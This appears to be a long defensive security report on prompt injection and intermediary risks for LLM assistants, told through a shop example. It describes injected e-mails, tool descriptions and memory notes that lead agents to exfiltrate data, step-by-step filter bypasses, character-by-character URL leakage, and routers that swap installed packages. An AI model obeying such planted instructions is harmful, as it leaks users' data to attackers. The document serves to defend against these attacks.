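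### EchoLeak, from an e-mail to leaked files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that one e-mail from outside could make it send confidential data to an attacker. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official record is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack through these steps:

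1. The attacker sends an employee an e-mail with instructions that look like an ordinary request to its human reader. Microsoft's filter for injected prompts doesn't recognise them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal documents and puts everything into one context.
3. The model follows the instructions. It writes confidential details into a web address and includes that address in its answer as the location of an image. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter misses this notation.
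4. The employee's chat window loads the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved domains, so the address leads to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request.
5. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, which records the address and the data in it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. An attack using that earlier flaw also began with an e-mail, but the victim had to click a link before any data left.

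Microsoft's three defences checked, respectively, for typical attack wording, links in one notation, and unapproved domains. The researchers got past each one by using a form it didn't check for. Access rights didn't stop the attack either, because the employee was allowed to read every file that Copilot opened for her.

Two broader rules would have made the attack much harder, regardless of its wording. The chat window could refuse to load any image whose address the model wrote, but users would lose a few pictures and might still click on links. Copilot could also keep outside e-mails away from confidential files, but then it couldn't compare a supplier's offer with the company's budget. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text with its source and instructing the model not to obey that text. This keeps more of the product useful but again relies on the model to follow the instruction.

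### Tool descriptions that collect conversations

When the shop connects its assistant to an outside tool, the model also reads the tool's description, which an MCP client loads as soon as it connects to the tool's server. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (April 2025) demonstrates the risk with a supposed spell checker. The tool's description contains an instruction to pass the tool the entire conversation as an argument once a common phrase such as "thank you" appears. When the model follows the instruction, the tool's operator receives every earlier message.

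The user is less likely to notice the tool because it stays inactive most of the time. An attacker could also choose a trigger such as a number formatted like a bank account number, and so collect mainly the conversations worth stealing.

Trail of Bits advises users to review every description before the model reads it and to disable servers they don't need. A server's operator can change a description after the review, so the client should also keep a copy of the approved version and warn the user if the description changes.

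The shop can also limit what a tool receives. Its parcel-tracking tool needs only a 12-digit parcel number. If the shop's server rejects anything else, each call can carry about 40 bits, or five characters of text. A malicious description could still make the model send a conversation in pieces, but 20,000 characters would take about 4,000 calls, and a rate limit would stop that. If the server also rejects numbers that don't match the customer's own orders, a call can reveal little more than which of her parcels the model looked up.

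### Instructions saved to memory

Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker could use an assistant's long-term memory to keep an injection active after its source had gone. Deleting a malicious e-mail, for example, doesn't help if the assistant has already saved part of it to memory.

Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, found a way to do this in ChatGPT. An e-mail could hide his instructions from the user in white text on a white background. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that one variant of his attack stored a command in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on AI agents that came from four research teams within ten days in July 2026.

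Signing the notes doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant wrote the planted note itself and the server would sign it like any other.

The server can, however, record where each note came from. A note in the shop's memory might look like this:

```
text:     "Send parcels to the pick-up point in Mill Street"
source:   product review, written by another user
written:  3 November 2026, conversation 8812
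expires:  3 December 2026
```

The server has to fill in the last three fields itself, because a model that has followed injected instructions might label the note as the customer's own wish. The server should also label a new note as outside text if the model read any outside text before writing it. Under this rule, most notes may soon have that label. The shop could avoid this by saving notes only from the customer's own messages.

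An expiry date limits how long a planted note keeps working. For a customer who chats once a day, a 30-day limit means the note can affect 30 conversations instead of 365 in a year. The 30 days must start when the server first saves the text, because if every use renewed the date, a note that appeared in each conversation would never expire. A summary that repeats an old note should keep that note's expiry date.

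Rollback means restoring an earlier state of the memory after someone discovers an attack. If the server records what the model read before writing each note, it can delete the notes from one source and everything the model derived from them. Restoring the whole memory to the day before the attack is simpler, but the customer also loses newer notes that she wanted. Neither method recovers a parcel already sent to Mill Street, so the shop should take delivery addresses from the customer's account and never from a note.

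### Checking the refund against the shop's records

The same rule applies to money. The shop should decide whether to pay from the customer's login and its own records, which the conversation can't change. The check inside `refund` could look like this:

```
refund(order_id, amount, login):
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if order is missing or order.customer != login.customer:
        return "order not found"
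    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
        return "amount not allowed"
    if order.refunded + amount > 50:
        approval = approvals.find(order_id, amount)
        if approval is missing, used or withdrawn:
            return "approval needed"
        mark approval as used
    add amount to order.refunded
    pay amount to the card used for the order
```

The model supplies only `order_id` and `amount`. The server adds `login` from the customer's session, and only logged-in employees can create an entry in `approvals`. The function has no argument for a recipient, so a hidden instruction can't redirect the money to another card. The database must also handle each refund as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could use the same approval.

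The 50-euro limit applies to the total refunded on the order. If the function checked only the current refund against the limit, a customer could recover the 900 euros she paid for her espresso machine in 18 refunds of 50 euros without any approval.

The table shows how the function handles the forged approval and two instructions hidden in product reviews.

| What the model has read | Refund it requests | Check | Result |
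|---|---|---|---|
| A forged approval in the conversation history | 900 euros on the customer's own order | The order is hers, but `approvals` has no entry | Refused |
| A review with an instruction to pay the reviewer | 900 euros on the reviewer's order | The order belongs to someone other than the logged-in customer | Refused |
| A review with an instruction to pay whoever is chatting | 40 euros on the customer's own order | The order is hers, and the amount needs no approval | Paid |

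Neither 900-euro refund goes through, however convincing the text was. The result would be the same if an intermediary had written the call in transit.

The 40-euro refund goes through because the shop's rules allow it. The reviewer gains nothing, but if 500 customers received 40 euros each, the shop would lose 20,000 euros. The shop could require customers to submit a complaint on a separate form before they get a refund. It could also have an employee review every further refund once automatic payments reach 500 euros in a day, which would limit the loss to that amount.

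In the contest, successful attacks usually left no trace in the model's final answer, and a model's summary of a refund case could be misleading in the same way. The page where employees approve refunds should therefore take the order, the price and earlier refunds from the shop's records, and display the model's summary separately.

### Filters and model training

Permission checks limit the damage once a model has followed an injection. Filters and training make it less likely that the model follows one.

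Filters look strongest in tests where the attacker can't adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, first with fixed attacks and then with versions rewritten by another language model. The rewriting model had six rounds for each attack and received only the success rate of each version. On GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. With another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

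Filters can also remove text that the agent needs. On every model, PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, reduced agents' completion rate on harmless tasks by a quarter to a half.

The user's request also affects how many attacks get through. On GPT-4o-mini, 17.3% of the rewritten attacks got past PIGuard when the request specified the action and all its details, compared with 54.2% when it left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Items on a to-do list are supposed to be instructions, so a filter can't identify a malicious one by its form.

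Meta SecAlign is a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks. A low rate on one set of tasks may therefore not apply to the tasks an agent performs in practice. Training and filters are still worthwhile if they cost little, because they increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, but the shop shouldn't rely on them to secure payments.

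### Fixing the plan before reading the text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restricts what outside text can influence. It uses one model to choose the actions and another to read the text. Suppose an employee of the shop asks an agent to summarise this week's reviews of the grinder and e-mail the summary to her manager. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no reviews. It writes a short program that fetches the reviews, has them summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
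2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the reviews.
3. A second model reads the reviews and writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter records which data each value came from. Before it sends the e-mail, it can apply a rule such as "customer data may go only to employees".

A hidden instruction in a review can distort the summary, but it can't add a refund or a second recipient, because the planning model finished the program before the reviews were read.

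In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much CaMeL reduces performance on 97 harmless tasks, in systems where a main agent passes work to specialised agents and each agent runs CaMeL separately. They set no rules for the data, so their results cover only the protection that comes from fixing the plan in advance.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
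|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84 of 97 | 71 of 97 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 97 | 37 of 97 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 of 97 | 41 of 97 | 24.6% | 0.4% |

Across all five models, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Stronger models generally lost fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 lost 13 tasks with no measurable gain in security, because no attack had succeeded against it to begin with. The researchers caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed.

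Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to finish its program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can read a file, discover that it needs another one and open it, but CaMeL can do this only if the program already includes that step. It therefore handles open-ended requests badly, and attacks get past filters most often on those requests.

Other tests also found that CaMeL failed to complete many harmless tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The developers were comparing CaMeL with their own system, which completed 59, and had to adapt CaMeL's code for the test.

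In the study by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL gave the best protection but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Two less strict designs are Progent, which limits which tools an agent may call, and ROPE, which checks whether sensitive arguments come from the user. They reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points, and attacks on them succeeded in at most 11% of cases for any type of request. For many companies, these designs are probably a better compromise, provided the most dangerous tools also have their own checks.

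CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a database of job applicants contained a hidden instruction. The main agent put a summary of the database into its instructions for a second agent, which was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The second agent's planning model treated the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request and also e-mailed the applicants' data to an outside address. When the researchers changed the system so that agents pass data separately from instructions, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but GPT-5.5 completed 64 tasks instead of 71.

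CaMeL also trusts whoever makes the request, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as one of three gaps in its security. In the shop's public chat, that person is a customer. CaMeL could protect her from a malicious review, but not the shop from a false claim in her own message, so `refund` would still need its checks.

### What permission checks miss

A permission check doesn't stop a harmful action that the user is allowed to take. The contest's organisers chose harmful actions related to the agent's task, such as marking an important e-mail as read. An application can ask the user to confirm an action, but people soon stop reading the requests if they appear for every e-mail. Confirmation is more useful for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a mailbox.

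Agents that operate a computer screen are especially hard to control this way, because almost everything they do is a click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to such agents, but a fake cookie notice still defeated it. The agent has to dismiss real cookie notices to use many websites, so a rule against clicking them would also block legitimate work.

Data can also leave through channels the user is allowed to use. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's Gemini about her schedule, it followed instructions in the invitation, summarised her private meetings and saved the summary in a new calendar event. In many companies, the attacker could read that event. Gemini had permission to read the calendar and to create events,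 so separate checks on the two actions would have allowed both. A rule that tracked the data could have kept the private details out of an event that outsiders could see. The attack no longer works.

An agent can leak data through the web addresses it opens even if it cannot alter them. After an earlier attack, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding information to the addresses it opened. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that Babo's ZombieAgent got around this with a set of prepared addresses, one for each letter and digit, which ChatGPT opened unchanged in the order that spelled out the stolen text. A 20-character password takes only 20 visits, so a limit on the number of visits would have to be very low. It would be safer to let the agent open only addresses that the user supplied or the company had approved.

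Permission checks don't catch false answers, because the model takes no action for the shop's software to check. A seller could hide an instruction in a review so that the assistant recommends his grinder or tells customers that its electric base can go in the dishwasher. The shop can show the reviews next to the assistant's summary so that customers can compare them. It should display safety information directly from its own product database, without having the model rewrite it.

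## Routers, gateways and resellers between client and provider

The shop's server sends its requests to the web address a developer entered in its settings. To get cheaper access, or to use several providers' models with one API key, the developer can replace the provider's address with a router's. The software often needs no other change, because routers accept requests in common provider formats.

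### Where the encryption ends

TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, encrypts the connection between two computers. When the shop calls a router, that connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request, chooses a provider, replaces the shop's router key with a provider's API key, and opens a second encrypted connection. The answer returns through the same two connections. Outsiders can't read either one, but the router holds the whole conversation as plain text. Its operator can read it without breaking any encryption, because the shop chose the router as the recipient.

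The operator could delete the sentence about 50 euros or raise the amount in a call to `refund`, although the checks in the shop's own code would still stop an unapproved payment. Developers who use a coding agent are in more danger, because its tools run commands on their computers. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that changes a command to install the Python package `requests` so that it installs `reqeusts`, a package that an attacker has published under the misspelt name. The altered call has the correct format, and the package comes from the usual public package repository.

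Requests can also pass through several intermediaries. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Crosley (2026) retells the study's example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from a larger aggregator, which uses the router OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company that runs the model. All four can read the request, but the developer chose only the reseller.

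### A test of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collected 400 free routers from public communities. They connected a coding agent to each one and gave it realistic tasks, such as installing packages and editing files. The agent ran in an isolated sandbox and executed every tool call the router returned. The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it replaced a command or package with an attacker-controlled one. They also sent their own AWS and Ethereum keys through the routers and watched for anyone using them.

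| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted AWS key that had passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers with triggers are among the eight free ones that injected code. Other accounts of the study give different totals. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), for example, counts 18 routers that abused credentials, probably by adding the case of the emptied wallet to the 17 cases with AWS keys.

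The sample of paid routers is too small to show that they are safer than free ones. If AWS keys leaked from both at the same rate, a sample of 28 paid routers would still contain no leaks about 30% of the time. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the rates don't apply to the gateways that large companies buy or build.

One of the routers with a trigger behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only in projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent was running commands without asking its user. A developer who tried a router with ten requests would not notice either trigger. Other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so nine is a minimum.

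An honest router can also expose its customers if it buys access from someone careless or dishonest. The researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in Chinese forums and chat groups that router operators use. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with it, which exposed the contents of more than seven sessions with the coding tool Codex. The researchers also set up badly secured routers as decoys, and other people built these into their own services. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens, and 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions passed through them. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for confirmation, so a malicious operator could have attacked the user just by rewriting a command.

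### Checking tool calls on the developer's computer

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that work without the provider's help. A policy gate blocks commands that download files from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores how suspicious each tool call looks. A log stores the requests and answers for later investigation but blocks nothing.

| Defence | Altered commands caught | Swapped packages caught | Harmless commands affected |
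|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Anomaly screening, set to give fewer false alarms | 43.5% | Almost none | 1% |

The researchers generated these commands with their own scripts, so real attacks may be harder to catch. If an agent runs 200 commands a day, the gate would wrongly block about two, and the screening at its more sensitive setting would flag about 13. The gate is clearly the better of the two, but an attacker who knows about it can put the harmful file on a permitted domain, and the gate stopped none of these attacks in a simple test.

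The gate also works only if its checking script runs, and Crosley warns that Claude Code treats some script failures as harmless and continues without the check. Developers should therefore try a forbidden command and confirm that the gate blocks it.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, investigated both resellers and the companies that run the models. His team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts and zero-data-retention settings that were ignored.

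Each prompt contained unique secrets, such as a web address, a password or an AWS key for an empty account. Moore sent each secret once, to a single provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. If someone later used the key, it must have come from that prompt. But the provider may have passed the prompt to other companies, so the key's use doesn't show which company leaked it.

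Moore narrowed this down by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and comparing which routes led to a secret being used. Thieves had obtained some secrets from requests that a host rejected before running the model, so Moore concluded that they had copied the traffic where it entered the host's systems. His team also used error messages and image downloads to map about 2,000 routes, but hundreds of them included a system it couldn't identify, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. It is harder to tell who leaked a secret on those routes.

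In the largest breach, thieves took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of AWS calls with the keys. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and tried to add their own users so they could return. An automatic scanner might open a link or test a key, but it wouldn't do all of that.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the three hosts didn't know about the intrusions until Dragos told them, although the earliest dated back to mid-July. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because those prompts went through the same systems. The thieves may have ignored most of the keys they saw, so the number of stolen keys is a poor measure of how many prompts they copied. For the same reason,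 a host may be unsafe even if nobody used the secrets sent to it.

The results on data retention don't depend on theft. Computers at a Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds, so the marking evidently didn't prevent these visits. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that one link was first opened from China 24 days after Moore sent it, so someone must have stored the address for at least that long.

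Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* identifies the laboratory as MiniMax and calls it a malicious provider. Calling it malicious goes too far, because the visits show that the text of the prompts, or at least the addresses in them, reached computers at the laboratory, but not why anyone opened those addresses.

### What OpenRouter and the hosts said

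OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three hosts. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one host's access point for one model. These endpoints must pass a test to get the label back. OpenRouter said that nobody had broken into its own systems, that it had notified customers who might be affected, and that it would adopt Moore's method for regular checks. By 1 December it still hadn't named the three hosts, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

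ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. These companies did publish reports of incidents, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* doesn't connect the reports with the removals. ENTER.CO summarises what they and a fourth company, Atlas Cloud, said:

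| Company | Its account |
|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled requests for one DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and may have had access until 8 November |
| Novita | A configuration error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API between 28 May and 11 November |
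| Atlas Cloud | It withdrew its models voluntarily for security tests after an incident involving another company |

Storing fewer prompts would have reduced the number Together AI lost, but it wouldn't have helped Phala's customers, because an intruder on a running server can copy prompts as they arrive. Even a host that stores nothing needs the prompt in readable form while the model runs. Novita's account could explain how prompts for one company reached another without anyone stealing them.

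### Break-ins at a company's own gateway

A company can avoid resellers by running its own gateway, often with the open-source program LiteLLM. Suppose it has 20 applications that use four providers. Without a gateway, it might have 80 API keys in 20 places. A gateway stores four provider keys and gives each application a virtual key, which works only at the gateway and can have its own spending limit. A thief who breaks into one application then gets one virtual key, but breaking into the gateway can expose all four provider keys, all 20 virtual keys and every prompt that passes through.

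Microsoft (2026) investigated such a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet:

1. The attackers probably got in through a function for testing MCP tools, which let them run commands. It normally required a login, but a flaw in a web library could allow attackers to bypass that check.
2. They read the gateway's settings from its running process, including provider keys, the gateway's master key and the address and password of its database.
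3. They removed other criminals' cryptocurrency miners from the machine and prepared it to run their own.
4. They used the database password to copy the stored model settings and virtual keys.
5. They added a login key of their own so that they could return.

The same report covers attacks on two related programs, RAGFlow and Kestra. RAGFlow finds passages in a company's documents for a model to use in its answers. Attackers changed one installation so that it sent them every provider key an administrator entered from then on. If the company had replaced a stolen key before cleaning the system, the attackers would have received the new one too. Kestra runs automated workflows, and attackers created one that read the settings of other programs on the same machine and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

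Microsoft recommends keeping management pages off the internet and storing provider keys in a secrets manager. But the gateway, like OpenCode Console, still needs the actual key for every request. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes attackers who searched LiteLLM's running process for the master key, which could be there even if no file contained it.

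A gateway's own users can sometimes obtain its provider key without breaking in. Crosley describes a LiteLLM flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user redirect a request, along with the gateway's provider key, to their own server. LiteLLM had a list of settings that users couldn't change, but the list was incomplete and the program didn't check for those settings inside other fields. A list of permitted destinations would have been safer, because it would have blocked any destination its author forgot.

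Gateway software can also contain malware. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP added credential-stealing code to two versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index, a public software repository. Those versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded them. A company that installs only versions it has already tested would have avoided them, though it also has to install security fixes promptly.

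### Resellers that deliver a different model

A reseller can charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one. The `model` field in the response doesn't prove which model ran, because the reseller can write anything there. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much either, since the reseller can use hidden system instructions to set the model's answer.

Security Arsenal describes a case in which software that scans the internet found a decoy endpoint, falsely relabelled it with the names of sought-after models and added it to directories of free services. A real coding agent then connected to the endpoint and sent its conversation, a list of files and its tool definitions. This single case is not enough to estimate how often resellers substitute models.

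A customer can check whether a reseller is substituting a cheaper model by sending the same questions through the reseller and directly to the provider. Suppose the advertised model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the cheaper one 70%. If the reseller always uses the cheaper model, 20 questions will usually reveal it. If it does so for only one request in ten, the expected score is 88%, and the customer needs about 1,500 questions to distinguish the drop from chance variation. The test fails if the reseller recognises the questions and sends only those to the advertised model.

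### Comparing the defences

The table shows what each defence does if the router is dishonest, and if the company that runs the model leaks prompts.

| Defence | Router alters a tool call | Router copies prompts | Host leaks prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Prevented | Prevented | Not prevented |
| Fixed list of endpoints | Prevented only if every listed service is honest | Same | Avoids unlisted hosts if everyone on the route respects the list |
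| Removing secrets before sending | No effect | Fewer secrets lost | Fewer secrets lost |
| Local policy on tool calls | Blocks calls that break a rule | No effect | No effect |
| Answers signed by the provider | Detected | No effect | No effect |
| Router in attested hardware | Prevented | Prevented | No effect |

A direct connection is best for the shop, which uses one provider and has little need for a router. However, its assistant will stop working when the provider has an outage, while a router could switch to another provider. Some developers can't connect directly because providers don't serve their region. Moore recommends that companies run models themselves where they can, and otherwise deal directly with a major provider.

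Companies that need a router should choose the hosts behind it rather than accept the default selection. Choosing the hosts doesn't control what a host does with a request after receiving it. If a customer had chosen only Novita for a MiniMax model, the configuration error could still have sent the prompt to MiniMax.

Removing secrets is worthwhile on every route. The shop's server could replace a customer's name and address with markers such as CUSTOMER_1 and put the real details back into the answer. Filters can recognise API keys by their format, but they will miss a business plan or a medical complaint written in ordinary sentences. A coding agent can often work without seeing a key if a tool on the developer's computer uses it and returns only the result.

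### What a signed answer would prove

A local policy can judge whether a command looks dangerous, but it can't tell whether the model wrote it. A digital signature from the provider could. For each answer, the provider would compute

```
s = Sign_sk(provider, model, Hash(request), Hash(answer), nonce, time)
```

Here sk is the provider's private key, and the nonce is a random value from the client's request. The client checks s with the provider's public key, recomputes both hashes, and compares the nonce with the one it sent. If everything matches, the provider has confirmed that it received exactly this request and returned exactly this answer under this model's name. A reseller couldn't pass off another company's model as the provider's, and a router couldn't change the tool call or resend an old answer.

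The signature has to cover the client's request. Otherwise a router could change the request, get the model to propose a different tool call, and deliver that call with a valid signature. According to Crosley, Liu and colleagues propose a signature that covers the model, the tool call, the reason the answer ended and the client's nonce. Those fields don't include the request, so the client wouldn't notice if a router had altered it.

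The signature wouldn't hide either text from the router. It also wouldn't prove that the provider ran the model it named, or that the model hadn't followed a prompt injection. The client also has to know in advance that the provider signs every answer, or the router could remove the signature undetected.

Many honest routers would fail the check because they convert each request into the provider's format and convert the answer back, so that customers can use one format for all models. Changing even the model name produces a different hash. E-mail has the same problem. Mail servers sign messages under the DKIM standard, but mailing lists and security filters often alter a message afterwards and invalidate its signature, according to the e-mail software vendor Halon. A router could pass on the original request and answer alongside the converted ones, but the client would then have to repeat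 the conversion to check it, which is much of the work the router is meant to do.

Streaming also makes signing answers harder. A provider usually sends an answer in pieces as the model produces it, and a coding agent may run the first tool call before the last piece arrives. If the signature came only at the end, the agent would have to wait for it before running any tool call. Otherwise, the provider would have to sign each tool call separately.

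Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signs tool calls in this way, and the MCP specification had no such mechanism either. The client can't use the `signature` field in Anthropic's reasoning blocks to detect an altered answer, because only Anthropic can verify the signature.

### Routers that the operator can't look into

Attested hardware protects against a dishonest router without any change by the provider. It relies on an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The hardware computes a hash of the program loaded into the enclave, called a measurement, and signs it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a router called AEGIS on this principle:

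1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that handles prompts. The client reviews it, builds the program and records its measurement.
2. At the start of a session, the client sends a nonce. The enclave returns a signed statement containing this nonce, its measurement and the certificate of the current connection.
3. The client sends its prompt only if all three are correct.
4. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged to a provider on a built-in list and returns the answer unchanged. The operator receives only billing and technical details, such as the number of tokens used.

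The certificate in the second step stops the operator from showing the client a genuine enclave's statement while terminating the encrypted connection outside that enclave. The built-in list prevents the kind of redirection that exposed LiteLLM's keys.

In tests, AEGIS blocked all four attacks that Liu and colleagues had defined, and added about six milliseconds to each request. The client has to review only 851 lines of its code. Xie and colleagues hid ten violations of the program's security rules in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. These results are encouraging for a pilot test, but an agent that misses two in ten violations shouldn't be the only reviewer.

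AEGIS achieves this by not converting between formats, a feature that many customers want from a router. If it did convert them, the measurement would prove only that a certain conversion program had run, and the client would have to review a much larger program to know that the conversion was faithful. The client also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and Amazon, the cloud company that operates the hardware. The protection ends at the provider, which must decrypt the prompt to run the model, so AEGIS wouldn't have prevented the breaches that Moore found at the hosts.

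### What encrypted traffic reveals

Neither the enclave nor ordinary encryption hides a message's length or timing, so anyone who can watch the connection can see both without running a router. When a provider streams an answer, the observer sees a sequence of encrypted pieces whose sizes and timing depend partly on the words inside. Someone can collect such sequences from their own conversations on a chosen topic, train a program to recognise them, and apply it to a stranger's traffic.

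Microsoft disclosed an attack of this type, called Whisper Leak, in November 2025. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) lists an internet provider, someone on the local network and another user of the same Wi-Fi router as possible observers. In tests, Microsoft's researchers could tell with over 98% success whether a conversation was on a particular topic, for models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The attack doesn't recover the text of the conversation.

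This is less useful to an observer when the topic is rare. Suppose the program is right 98% of the time, both for conversations on the topic and for all others, and one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic. Among a million conversations, it would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag about 20,000. Flagging only the clearest matches would reduce the false alarms but miss more conversations on the topic. An observer who already suspects a particular person needs far fewer correct guesses.

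OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced countermeasures after the disclosure. A provider can blur the pattern with padding, a random amount of meaningless text added to each piece before encryption. For an answer sent in 500 pieces, an average of 20 extra characters per piece adds only about 10 kilobytes. Padding doesn't hide the timing, so the provider can also send several words together at regular intervals, which makes the answer appear less smoothly. Sending the whole answer at once hides the pattern almost completely, but the user has to wait for it and the observer can still estimate its total length.

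Padding by the provider protects only the connection between the provider and the shop's server. If that server removes the padding and streams the answer word by word to the customer's browser, someone on the customer's Wi-Fi network can analyse that traffic. The shop therefore needs to pad its connection to the browser or send its answers in larger pieces.
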